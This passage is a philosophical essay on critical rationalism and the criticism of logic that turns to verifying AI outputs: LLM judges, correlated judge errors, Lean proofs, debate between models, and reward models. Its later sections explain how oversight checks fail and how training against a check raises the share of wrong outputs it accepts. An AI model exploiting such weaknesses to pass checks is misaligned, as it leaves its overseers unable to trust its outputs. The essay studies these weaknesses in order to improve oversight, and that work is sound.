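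Failing such a test is more informative. Yudkowsky points out that people who lose their religion begin to question it while they still believe, rather than first emptying their minds and reconsidering it from a neutral position. They notice that their prayers go unanswered, or that the creation story makes little sense even on its own terms. Anything that makes them doubt the Bible in general also makes them doubt its assurance that it is the word of God. Similarly, Yudkowsky says he would have to question his own rule if even the simplest and most stable regularities stopped holding. The creationist can protect his belief from such discoveries by renaming his circular argument, and Yudkowsky expects some people to call even a scrap of paper with the words "Trust me" a "reflective loop".

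## Criticising logic while using it

Yudkowsky's imagined minds learn the opposite of what everyone else learns from experience, but they reason by ordinary logic. They hold that if a rule has always failed, they should keep it. Their own rule has always failed, so they conclude that they should keep it. Logicians call an inference of this form (if A, then C; A; therefore C) *modus ponens*, and it is hard to imagine arguing about anything without it, including whether modus ponens itself is sound.

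If critics must use logic and nobody can criticise it, pancritical rationalism fails by Bartley's own test. One could go further and argue that rules beyond criticism are justified once and for all, in which case Albert's trilemma fails too. The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who argued with Albert for decades, drew both conclusions.

### Apel's final ground

Apel (1976), in *El problema de la fundamentación filosófica última desde una pragmática trascendental*, accepted critical examination as such and asked what must be in place for one person's criticism to be valid for others. He called this inquiry transcendental pragmatics. It is transcendental in Kant's sense because it looks for the conditions that make something possible, and it belongs to pragmatics because it studies what people do when they speak, as well as the sentences they use.

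His argument depends on the idea of a performative contradiction. Suppose Anna tells a caller, in fluent English, that she does not speak English. Her sentence does not contradict itself, and the same words could be true of somebody else. But she cannot say them in English without making them false. Rähme's *Performative Inkonsistenz für Fallibilisten* provisionally defines an attempt to assert something as performatively inconsistent exactly when what the speaker asserts contradicts something she presupposes in asserting it.

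Apel's own example is "I hereby doubt that I exist", which he took from Jaakko Hintikka's reading of Descartes. Nobody can doubt anything without existing. But nobody can prove her existence by deducing it from "I think" either. Hamlet thinks a great deal and has never existed, so the deduction works only if we assume that the thinker is real, which is what it was supposed to prove. Apel generalised from this case:

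1. Anyone who criticises a claim is arguing.
2. People who argue rely on certain presuppositions, including some rules of logic.
3. Nobody can deny these presuppositions in an argument without a performative contradiction, because the argument relies on them.
4. Nobody can deduce them from anything else without begging the question, because the deduction relies on them too.
5. If a presupposition meets both conditions, everybody who argues has already accepted it.
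6. Such a presupposition needs no further reason and is beyond criticism, so it is a final ground.

Albert would say that Apel has arbitrarily stopped justifying at step 6. Apel replies that the trilemma arises only if justifying a statement means deducing it from other statements. He reflects on what he is doing when he argues and finds, without deducing the presuppositions, that he already relies on them. He does not think it arbitrary to stop there, because anyone who asks him for a further reason is also arguing and so relies on them too.

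Aristotle had made a similar argument. In a passage that Apel quotes, he says that only uneducated people demand a demonstration of the law of non-contradiction, the principle that no statement is both true and false. But he thought he could refute anyone who denied the law, as long as the person was willing to say something, and he compared an opponent who would not argue to a plant.

Apel uses the same idea against Popper's faith in reason. Popper had concluded that people must choose reason without having a reason to. Apel answers that a person must already follow rules to understand what he is doing as a choice between alternatives, so deciding for reason only confirms what he has already accepted. Defending irrationalism is contradictory because it requires argument. A person could escape the contradiction by giving up argument, even with himself, but Apel thinks he would end up destroying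 himself.

*¿Relativismo o transcendentalidad histórica?*, a study of the dispute, lists what Apel counted as presuppositions of argument, including the speaker's own existence, the external world, a real and an ideal community of people who argue, and some basic logic. He also adopted Jürgen Habermas's view that speakers claim that what they say is meaningful, true, sincere and right by the relevant norms. Step 3 is convincing for the speaker's existence but less so for other items. Apel held that even the last human being, thinking alone, would have to suppose that an unlimited ideal community could check his thoughts. If this man said that nobody could ever check them, he might be wrong, but it is hard to see how he would be contradicting himself.

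### Albert's replies

Albert and Apel were already in dispute when Apel's essay appeared in German. Albert had answered Apel's objections and attacked his whole philosophy in *Transzendentale Träumereien* ("Transcendental Daydreams") in 1975, and he returned to the subject in 1982. Havlík reports that the later book compares philosophers like Apel to the baron who pulled himself out of the swamp. Albert granted that the baron lied to amuse people, while these philosophers conducted dry inquiries with the best of intentions. He also found Apel inconsistent for accepting fallibilism in the empirical sciences but refusing to apply it to the conditions of argument.

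Apel refused because he thought that fallibilism leads to a paradox like the liar's when applied to itself, since if the principle is fallible, then to that extent it is not fallible. Albert said that this objection had no basis, and he was right, because it does not follow from the fact that fallibilism may be mistaken that it is mistaken.

Kuhlmann (1981), in *Reflexive Letztbegründung*, took up Apel's thesis that nobody can step outside the situation of arguing. According to Havlík, Apel and Kuhlmann held that the trilemma is a problem only for people who take a "theoretical attitude" to the presuppositions of argument, and not for those with a "strictly reflexive attitude", who attend to what makes their own arguing possible. Albert thought they had invented the reflexive attitude to protect their illusions from criticism.

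That charge alone would not trouble Apel, who openly puts the presuppositions beyond criticism and gives an argument for doing so. It is more effective to ask how he knows what they are. A person who reflects on her own arguing arrives at a claim about everyone who argues, and that claim may be wrong. Habermas, who shared much of Apel's programme, regarded such results as hypothetical rather than ultimate. Apel conceded, while discussing proofs of consistency in mathematics, that nobody knows definitively which results belong to the permanent philosophical core and which may need revision. If so, a final ground may exist, but nobody can be certain of having found it. Albert was still criticising Apel and Habermas in *Kritik des transzendentalen Denkens* (2003), nearly thirty years after his first reply.

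### Indispensable rules and valid rules

Even a correct list of presuppositions would not give Apel everything he wanted, because these two claims are different:

- People cannot argue without relying on a certain rule.
- The rule is valid, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

The example of "I exist" hides the difference between having to presuppose something and its being true. Anna has to exist to say anything, so in her case the presupposition must be true. People have to use a rule of logic in order to argue, but the rule may still have exceptions. Similarly, a shopkeeper with only one pair of scales has to use them to weigh anything, even though they may be wrong. In 1968 the philosopher Barry Stroud raised this objection to transcendental arguments in general. They may show that we have to believe something, but not that it is true.

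For about two thousand years, from Aristotle onwards, logicians accepted the inference from "All As are Bs" to "Some As are Bs". On the modern reading of "all", the inference fails when there are no As. If no lorry came on Sunday, then all the lorries that came on Sunday were green, because none was any other colour, but it is false that some of them were green. Relying on this rule did not make it valid. People could have argued perfectly well without it, so it was never indispensable, but Apel still needs to explain why relying on an indispensable rule should be different.

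He might say that nobody can meaningfully doubt an indispensable rule, because the doubter would be using it. This would show at most that nobody can argue for the doubt. The rule could still have exceptions that nobody can point out.

So Apel has not given logic a positive justification. But he may still have refuted Bartley's claim that everything is open to criticism. If nobody can argue against a rule without relying on it, that claim is doubtful whether or not the rule is valid.

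### A dogma under another name

Bartley himself conceded much on this point. Apel quotes him with approval as saying that logic cannot be part of the totality that people test, because it is inseparable from the practice of critical discussion. Cíntora quotes the phrase "absolute presupposition of critical argument" from the second edition of Bartley's book. The German philosopher Hans Lenk said more precisely that at least some logical rules are exempt from rational revision because they are part of the idea of criticism.

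Cíntora likened the value of argument to a dogma and says much the same of this minimal logic, which includes modus ponens and the law of non-contradiction. Its rules are "criticisable" but "not revisable", because people can argue against them only by assuming them. On this view, Bartley kept some dogmas and relabelled them as rational presuppositions. Popper, by contrast, admitted his faith openly. Cíntora concludes that the choice between their positions may be a matter of taste.

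Even if minimal logic is a dogma, the religious believer whom Bartley wanted to answer holds it too. He uses modus ponens when he draws a conclusion from scripture and when he says "you too" to the rationalist, so he cannot cite it as the rationalist's own commitment to justify having one himself. Bartley's concession therefore does not revive the believer's argument. But it conflicts with Bartley's promise that everything is open to criticism if Cíntora is right that a critic cannot succeed against a rule he has to use, which Miller denies.

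### Refuting a rule with its own help

In his autobiography, Popper claimed that people can establish the validity of some rules without using them, and gave "A, therefore A" as an example. Miller complains that Popper gave no hint of how to do this. Miller prefers to put forward all the rules of logic as conjectures and invite people to look for counterexamples, which are arguments that follow a rule but have true premises and a false conclusion.

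Miller's main example is a common mistake that logicians call affirming the consequent and he calls "modus morons":

If A, then C.  
C.  
Therefore, A.

A counterexample is easy to check. In the argument "If 10 is divisible by 4, then 10 is even; 10 is even; therefore, 10 is divisible by 4", both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Miller uses the Amazon as his example. Someone who thinks it is the greatest river in every respect can agree that if it is not the longest river, it is still the most voluminous, and that it is the most voluminous, but she will not conclude that it is not the longest.

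Neither counterexample depends on the rule. Miller also shows how a critic could construct one using only the rule itself. Suppose the rule's defender accepts the standard definition of "if", on which "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let E be "10 is even" and O be "10 is odd".

1. E is true.
2. If "if O, then E" is true, then E is true. (If E were false, O would be true, so "if O, then E" would be false.)
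3. If O is false, then E is true.
4. "If O, then E" is true. (From 2 and 1, by the rule.)
5. O is false. (From 3 and 1, by the rule.)

The argument "if O, then E; E; therefore O" has the disputed form. According to lines 4 and 1, its premises are true, and according to line 5, its conclusion is false. The defender cannot complain that the critic relied on his rule, because she is giving a reductio, not begging the question.

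According to Miller, Jonas Nilsson, who also writes as a critical rationalist, thinks it problematic for a critic to presuppose the rule she is attacking, and suggests that she rebuild her argument using other rules. She might also propose a stricter version of the rule that excludes cases like the counterexample. Logicians could repair the inference from "all" to "some" this way, by restricting it to cases where there is at least one A.

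Miller thinks that a critic should try to use only the disputed rule, rather than avoid it. If she uses several rules and reaches a counterexample, she has to decide which rule to blame, just as the student with the thermometer had to decide which premise to blame. He admits that using only one rule is difficult, because she may also need rules for "if" and "and", and another to get from a particular counterexample to the statement that one exists.

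People who trust the other rules will find Nilsson's method more convincing, while Miller's is aimed at somebody who insists on the disputed rule. Nilsson's larger theory, as Havlík describes it, explains how people can revise their standards of inquiry without treating any of them as fixed. But his method can't be used against a rule that every argument relies on, because the critic would have no other rules with which to rebuild her case.

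Miller's method can produce spurious counterexamples, as his simplest example shows. The absurd rule "A, therefore C" lets people infer anything from anything. Starting from "E is true", a critic can use it to infer "E is false". The argument "E, therefore E" then appears to have a true premise and a false conclusion, and since it is an instance of the absurd rule, the rule appears to have a counterexample. But "E, therefore E" is valid. The critic is right that the rule leads to disaster, but she reached her counterexample by bad reasoning, and it is not a real one. In the case of affirming the consequent, by contrast, she can check by arithmetic that 10 is not odd.

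Miller admits a more general gap. In each derivation he has shown only that "if the rule R is valid then it is not valid". To conclude that the rule is invalid, the critic needs a further inference. Writing V for "the rule is valid", it is:

If V, then not-V.  
Therefore, not-V.

This is a form of indirect proof, the rule behind every reductio. The gap barely weakens the case against affirming the consequent, because someone who rejects indirect proof can still look at the number 10. It matters more when the critic's target is indirect proof. Suppose a critic shows that if indirect proof is valid, then it is invalid. People who trust the rule will conclude that it is invalid and give up the rule that led them to this conclusion, but people who never trusted it cannot reach the conclusion this way. Miller planned to return to the problem elsewhere.

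A critical rationalist could say that the critic does not need the last step, because anyone who still calls the rule valid must also call it invalid, and can hardly be comfortable with that. But this discomfort depends on accepting the law of non-contradiction.

### The law of non-contradiction

To refute the law of non-contradiction, a critic needs a statement that is both true and false. The best-known candidate is the liar sentence, "What I am now saying is false". The philosopher Graham Priest argues that it is both.

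If a critic is right that some statements are both true and false, the law of non-contradiction is false. But its defender can reply that the law may also be true. This reply has formal support, because in a logic that Priest published in 1979, every instance of the law is true and some instances are also false. To rule out the reply, the critic would have to insist that the law cannot be both true and false, which applies the law to itself.

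As Miller says, a reductio can legitimately use the law of non-contradiction to attack that law. But someone who then gives up the law altogether no longer has to treat any contradiction as a refutation, including the one that persuaded him to give it up. Giving up affirming the consequent does not create this problem, because the number 10 is still a counterexample to it. Someone who wants to keep the law of non-contradiction can always reject another premise instead, for example by saying that the liar's sentence is neither true nor false.

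Miller's method therefore seems unable to refute this law, as Cíntora would expect. But this does not show that argument depends on the whole law. Aristotle's opponent has to exclude something when he speaks, which requires only that some statements are not both true and false. Priest can treat the liar's sentence as an exception and still object if Anna says that the lorry both came and did not come.

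Popper thought that accepting even one contradiction would make criticism impossible, because we would then have to accept every statement. In standard logic, anyone who accepts both A and not-A can infer any statement B. From A she infers "A or B", and since not-A excludes A, she infers B. Priest avoids this by rejecting the inference from "A or B" and "not-A" to B. But whereas Popper could reject a theory simply for contradicting itself, Priest needs some further way to tell acceptable contradictions from unacceptable ones.

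Logicians can compare the two positions by asking how well each deals with the paradoxes and which familiar inferences they would have to give up under each. Albert proposed comparing the principle of justification with a rival in much the same way. Such a comparison could lead a reasonable person to change her mind about the law of non-contradiction, though it will not refute the law. To that extent the law is open to criticism, and Cíntora is wrong to call it unrevisable.

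It is much harder to see how anyone could criticise the weaker principle that not every statement is true. Someone who accepted every statement would also accept that he was wrong, and it would make no difference to him. Critics have to rely on this principle because they want to exclude something, so the principle may well refute Bartley by the test he set himself. It is also of little use to Apel, who hoped to find the foundations of ethics among the presuppositions of argument, because nobody can learn how to treat other people from the fact that some statements are not true.

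## Accepting or rejecting what an AI system says

When the neighbour told Anna about the Friday lorry, she could check his claim from her window. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased language model had produced. Few people could check even one of them in a day. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 families of results. Anyone who wants to use one of these results in the near future must accept or reject it before mathematicians have read all the manuscripts.

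People who rely on AI systems at this scale leave much of the checking to other programs. A verifier is a program, model or person that accepts or rejects an AI system's output. Engineers call a language model in this role a judge. Judges are fast and cheap, but they also make mistakes, so somebody has to check them too.

### Checking the checker

Suppose a company wants to know how often its judge is right about code. It can compare the judge's verdicts with test results, but tests miss bugs. To improve on the tests, the company must either do the judge's work itself or find a stronger judge, whose accuracy is just as hard to measure. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for checking claims in networks of AI agents, calls this a "measurement regress".

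*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) calls an ungrounded chain of judges "trust recursion" and describes a system that had this problem. A language model broke mathematical problems into parts and stated a condition for each part, and an algebra program checked whether the condition held. The program gave the right answer in all 42 of its own test cases, but it checked whatever condition the model stated, even when that condition was the wrong one.

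According to Yin, such a chain can end at the core of a formal system whose rules a program can apply mechanically, at a definition, or at a conventional standard, such as the units ultimately used to calibrate measuring instruments. It cannot end at another language model, because that model's errors are likely to resemble the first model's.

Albert might have called these endings dogmas. Definitions and conventions avoid this objection because they claim so little. Nobody can be mistaken in adopting a unit of length, but you can't learn how long a table is by adopting one, and any particular ruler may be inaccurate. A sound place to stop doesn't guarantee good results either. Yin's model solved all 20 problems every time without the checking system. With it, the model solved only 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, mainly because it often broke the problems up badly.

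### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the rules. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms. This is positive justification, which Popper, Albert and Bartley wanted to do without, but it is relative to the axioms and applies only to the theorem as written. A critical rationalist can still welcome the check because anyone with a computer can repeat it, and Popper wanted scientists to stop at statements that others can easily test.

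Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's release had a Lean version. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, leaving 719, and revised fourteen others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that some of the revisions clarified what the manuscripts asserted and assumed, as well as correcting their proofs. It also cites a company representative, quoted by Retraction Watch, as saying that about half the results were released without full verification.

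A proof can be flawless and still prove the wrong thing. Suppose someone wants to show that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and writes the theorem like this:

*For every number N there are two different primes p and q, both greater than N, such that p − q ≤ 2.*

She forgot to say that p is the larger prime. If p is 101 and q is 211, then p − q is −110, which is no more than 2. The theorem is therefore trivially true, since there are always two primes above N and she can call the smaller one p. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but nobody would learn anything from that proof about primes that differ by 2.

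The doubt is now about the statement rather than the proof. Yin finds the same weakness in Safe, a system that uses Lean to check a language model's reasoning step by step, because a language model also writes the statements that Lean checks. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published two months before the larger release, the model that found the results also translated each argument into Lean. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi pointed out that the Lean proofs do not show that all ten results prove what they are supposed to.

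Even so, the move usually helps a lot, because a theorem takes far less time to read than its proof. A critic can test the statement like any other claim, and the pair 101 and 211 is enough to show the mistake about primes.

Some checks also fail to detect that an answer is incomplete. If a model says that the solution of x² = 2x is x = 2, a program can substitute 2 and confirm that both sides equal 4. The equation also holds for x = 0, but the program will not detect the omission because it tests only the value it was given. Yin's system failed in this way on a problem whose answers were 0 and 2. A program that solves the equation itself and compares the full list of solutions with the model's answer would catch the mistake. No program can produce a full list of correct answers for most questions about the world, such as which diseases could explain a patient's symptoms.

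### Trusting a source with a good record

Where no proof is available, people usually judge a source by its track record. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) bases trust in AI systems partly on demonstrated competence. It proposes agreed thresholds for each subject, which a system would have to reach in expert-supervised tests before people use it widely. The paper describes its general approach as close to reliabilism.

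A system's record is useful for judging its next answer only to the extent that the past cases resemble the new one. OpenAI published results on which it thought the model had succeeded, so even if nearly all of them are correct, they are little guide to how the model would do on a new problem. The early corrections are no better a guide, because the 17 of 722 manuscripts (2.4 per cent) that OpenAI withdrew or revised reflect only the errors that people had found and acted on by then.

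Marchal and colleagues also recognize that a record becomes hard to compile when a system's knowledge exceeds that of the people assessing it. They suggest that assessors then check whether its reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. They also want systems to state the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold, which is close to what Popper asked of scientists. Language models often give plausible explanations that do not reflect how they reached their answers, but a critic can still use a stated condition. If a model's forecast comes with the condition that it fails if interest rates rise, the critic can watch interest rates without knowing where the forecast came from.

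### Passing one critic, or two

Critics look for errors, and their failure to object to an output does not certify that it is correct. The confidence we gain in an output when a critic raises no objection depends on how often that critic objects to wrong outputs and how often it objects to right ones.

Suppose that 70 of every 100 outputs are correct, and that a critic objects to 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. It objects to 18 wrong outputs and 7 right ones. Of the 75 that remain, 63 are correct, so an output with no objection is correct with probability 63/75, or 0.84. In general, if p is the proportion of outputs that are correct, a the proportion of wrong outputs the critic objects to, and b the proportion of right ones, the probability is

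p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

If we add a second critic with the same rates and keep only the outputs neither objects to, the result depends on whether the two critics make the same mistakes.

| Critics | Correct outputs that pass | Wrong outputs that pass | Probability that a passing output is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| One | 63 | 12 | 0.84 |
| Two, making their mistakes independently | 56.7 | 4.8 | 0.92 |
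| Two, making identical mistakes | 63 | 12 | 0.84 |

A second critic can even make it less likely that an output that passes is correct. If it misses exactly the errors the first one missed but objects to a different selection of correct outputs, 56.7 correct outputs and 12 wrong ones pass, and the probability falls to about 0.83.

Miller would deny that 0.84 is a reason to believe any particular output, for the reasons he gives about surviving tests in general. To decide whether the second critic is worth paying for, the company still has to find out how often the two critics make the same mistakes.

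Language models share a good many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly so when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined a panel of nine judges and found 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total, on which all nine were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, there should have been fewer than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts the average correlation r among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

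n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The panel of nine, where the correlation was 0.39, is equivalent to about 2.2. As the number of judges grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so even a thousand judges with a correlation of 0.21 would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had a model score pairs of attempts at computing tasks, one successful and one failed. It gave the successful attempt the higher score 74.7 per cent of the time with a single evaluation and 77.4 per cent with sixteen. Repetition averages out random variation but does not correct errors the judge makes consistently. Changing the type of judge is more promising, but it does not always work either. *Decision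 Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making such decisions, and found that the two kinds tended to make the same mistakes.

### What a critic has to see

Some blind spots occur because people don't show the judge the relevant evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the cost. A judge that saw only this cautious answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it noted that the first one gives a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot.

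Kumar and colleagues used seven public datasets and varied only what the judge saw. On 1,100 claims that people had already labelled, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on sound claims and its accuracy on unsound ones. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, did worse without the document than the cheapest did with it.

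Looking harder for contradictions within an answer was no substitute for the source. When Kumar and colleagues added a program that searched for contradictions, the share of marked errors the judge found fell from 65 to 30 per cent, because the wrong answers were internally consistent. Coherentists face the same problem when they try to distinguish a coherent body of knowledge from a carefully written novel.

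False objections were as serious a problem as missed errors. Without the original article, one judge objected to 93 per cent of the wrong sentences in news summaries, but also to 80 per cent of the correct ones. If 70 per cent of the sentences are correct, only a third of its objections are sound, barely more than if it objected at random. With the article, it objected to 84 per cent of the wrong sentences and 31 per cent of the correct ones, so 54 per cent of its objections would be sound under the same assumption.

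False objections rose back to 70 per cent when the judge was given someone else's correct summary as well as the article. Kumar and colleagues think the judge objected to sentences merely because the other summary did not mention the same facts. The judge treated a missing justification as evidence of an error, a confusion Bartley would have recognised.

These mistakes matter more when a system acts on them. In another experiment, models wrote 1,080 responses to instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, and met 84 per cent of the requirements. Each model then revised its own responses once, and a program counted how many requirements the revised responses met.

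| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Objections from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no objections | 87% |
| Objections from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| An exact list of the requirements not met | 90% |

When the models acted on the uninformed judge's objections, they met 90 requirements they had previously missed but broke 331 they had met. This judge was an extreme case because it saw neither the task nor its requirements. In a smaller follow-up, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge the user's request but not the specific requirements, and acting on its objections still made the responses worse.

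The three authors work for a company, Hosho. Only 32 of the 81 quantitative predictions they tested met the standard they had set in advance, and outsiders cannot yet verify when they set it. Their finding that uninformed objections do harm is better supported than most of their findings, because it recurred when they repeated the experiment and when they used a judge from another developer.

An objection also has to give people something to examine. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) recounts that Melissa Lee, writing in The Conversation, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the more spectacular results in OpenAI's release. The answer she got was that the result was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. By Popper's standard, a verdict like this is a criticism only if it identifies a faulty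 step. Pointing out the sign error was a criticism, because any mathematician could check the line in question.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a way to get useful objections to answers that a judge could not assess alone. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. If a false answer depends on a false step, the opponent can point to it, and the judge has to examine only that step.

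*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments with debate between AI models. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the debaters were trained or selected to be persuasive. But the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without this advantage, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the evidence the debaters passed on, which would fit Kumar and colleagues' findings about judges who lack the source.

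Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both methods with two model judges on claims about Covid and the climate. An adviser who was right improved the judges' accuracy more than a debate did, but one who was wrong reduced it sharply, so debate was safer, especially for the weaker judge.

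Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most people. They chose the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no hidden text to draw on, argued for the two statements in three turns each of at most 100 words. People who judged the debates chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent after it. When a single adviser replaced the debate, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

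That is a real improvement, but random guessing would have been right half the time. The debates mostly undid the harm from the judges' false beliefs, and the judges still chose the wrong statement in about two cases out of five.

Results for model judges were mixed. When the researchers had not given the models a belief beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although the fall could be chance. Different starting points may explain some of the difference between people and models. By the same calculation as for people who listen to critics, if 41.3 per cent of judges are right at the start, debate helps as long as mistaken judges change their minds more than about 0.7 times as often as correct ones. If 85.3 per cent are right, mistaken judges have to change their minds almost six times as often. But GPT-5.2 started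 nearly as high and still improved, so starting points cannot be the whole explanation.

When panels of judges that were copies of the same model discussed their verdicts, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. This happened even when the correct judges had been more confident. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

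Nobody knows yet whether critics will keep up with the systems they examine. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Saunders and colleagues, in 2022 work on self-critiquing, found that larger models write better criticisms but also produce answers that are harder to criticise. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often for a given difference in strength, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

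### Where the rates come from

The company could calculate the value of its critic only because it knew that 70 per cent of outputs were correct and how often the critic objected to correct and incorrect outputs. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating such rates from a small set of trusted examples, and checking which mistakes the judges share before deciding how to combine their votes.

A small set of outputs known to be wrong gives only a rough estimate of how often a critic catches errors. If the critic objects to 30 of 50 such outputs, the best estimate is 60 per cent, but anything from about 46 to 74 per cent is plausible. The probability that a passing output is correct then lies between 0.80 and 0.89, even if the other two figures are exact. The figures may also stop applying when the work changes. If the company moves to harder problems, of which the system solves only 40 per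 cent, an output that passes the same critic has a 0.60 probability of being correct. In practice the critic's rates would probably change too.

The trusted examples may also contain mistakes. In a study of fictional medical cases, Yin used a simple rule to find confident diagnoses that a model had made without enough evidence. The rule flagged three, one of which a human reviewer had marked as correct. Yin concluded that the rule was right about that one. If the reviewer's verdict had been used as a trusted example without question, the rule's correct result would have been counted as an error.

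Something similar happened on a larger scale with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. An AI system's solution counts as correct if it passes the tests that come with the problem. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models had often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. People had been blaming the solutions, but by Duhem's argument a failed test shows only that the solution or the test is at fault.

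OpenAI chose to audit the problems most likely to have flawed tests, so the audit does not show that the tests for the other 362 problems are as bad. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, so a model may pass by remembering a solution rather than working one out.

OpenAI's auditors could be mistaken too. Anyone who doubts them can take one of the 82 problems, read what the software was supposed to do, and run the test on a solution that does it. If the test rejects that solution, a programmer can see why by reading a few lines of code.

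## Relying on a reward signal in training

A reward signal is the score that a training process pushes an AI system to increase. A company that checks finished code with a faulty test may reject good work. If it also uses the test results as a reward signal to train a model, it changes what the model writes next. The company is then using the test to check code that the test's earlier results helped shape.

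In one common training method, group relative policy optimisation, the model answers the same question several times and a verifier gives each answer a reward. As Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the process then calculates each answer's "advantage":

(reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

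Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one answer in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is about 2.5. If six of the eight earn the reward, each has an advantage of about 0.5. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one, whether or not the answer deserved its reward.

In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check, which compares an answer with a known solution or runs a program on test cases. An essay or a piece of advice usually offers nothing to compare or run, so developers rely on human preferences. Raters look at pairs of answers and choose the better one in each pair. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. In the usual version it gives every answer a score, such that

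P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point higher than the other answer, the reward model predicts that raters will choose A 73 per cent of the time. With a two-point lead, it predicts 88 per cent. The model can then score millions of answers that no rater will see. Yang and colleagues stress that scores from reward models and language-model judges remain proxies for what developers want.

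### A conjecture about what people want

Suppose somebody asks why a company thinks its model gives good advice. The company answers that the advice earns a high reward. It trusts the reward because a reward model assigned it, and it trusts the reward model because that model agrees with human raters. But the raters may have preferred whichever answer sounded more confident, or they may have cared about accuracy without having time to check it. Even if their choices reflected exactly what they cared about, other people may care about something else. This is the regress problem again, and in practice developers stop at the raters' choices.

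A critical rationalist would treat the reward signal as a conjecture. The boldest version is that, given any two answers, people would prefer the one with the higher reward if they knew the relevant facts. A single pair in the wrong order refutes this, and nobody who works with reward models believes it. Developers need only the weaker conjecture that, among the answers the model will actually produce, those with higher rewards are usually better.

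Criticising even the weaker version requires a judgement that does not come from the reward, for instance from running a program or looking up a fact. Duhem's difficulty applies here too. If an expert dislikes an answer that scored well, the reward model may be wrong, the raters may have misread their instructions, or the expert may have made a mistake.

Developers could try to justify the conjecture by comparing the reward model's scores with a fresh set of human ratings. Close agreement would give some support for using the reward model on answers like those the raters saw. But those answers came from the model being trained before its training began, and the training is meant to change how it answers.

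### Passing a check that selected you

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are correct. An automatic check accepts 95 per cent of the correct outputs and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Training then rewards whatever the check accepts, and by the end the check accepts 60 per cent of the wrong outputs, while everything else stays the same.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
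| Correct outputs accepted | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 9 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are correct | 91% | 15% |

The check applies the same rule as before, but training has made the mistakes the check accepts more common and the mistakes it rejects rarer. A wrong output used to have a 99 per cent chance of failing and now has a 40 per cent chance, so in Mayo's terms the check is no longer a severe test.

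Training normally also produces more correct outputs, which partly offsets this. About 870 of the 1,000 outputs would have to be correct for the accuracy of the accepted ones to return to 91 per cent. The check would then raise the company's confidence in an output only from 87 to 91 per cent.

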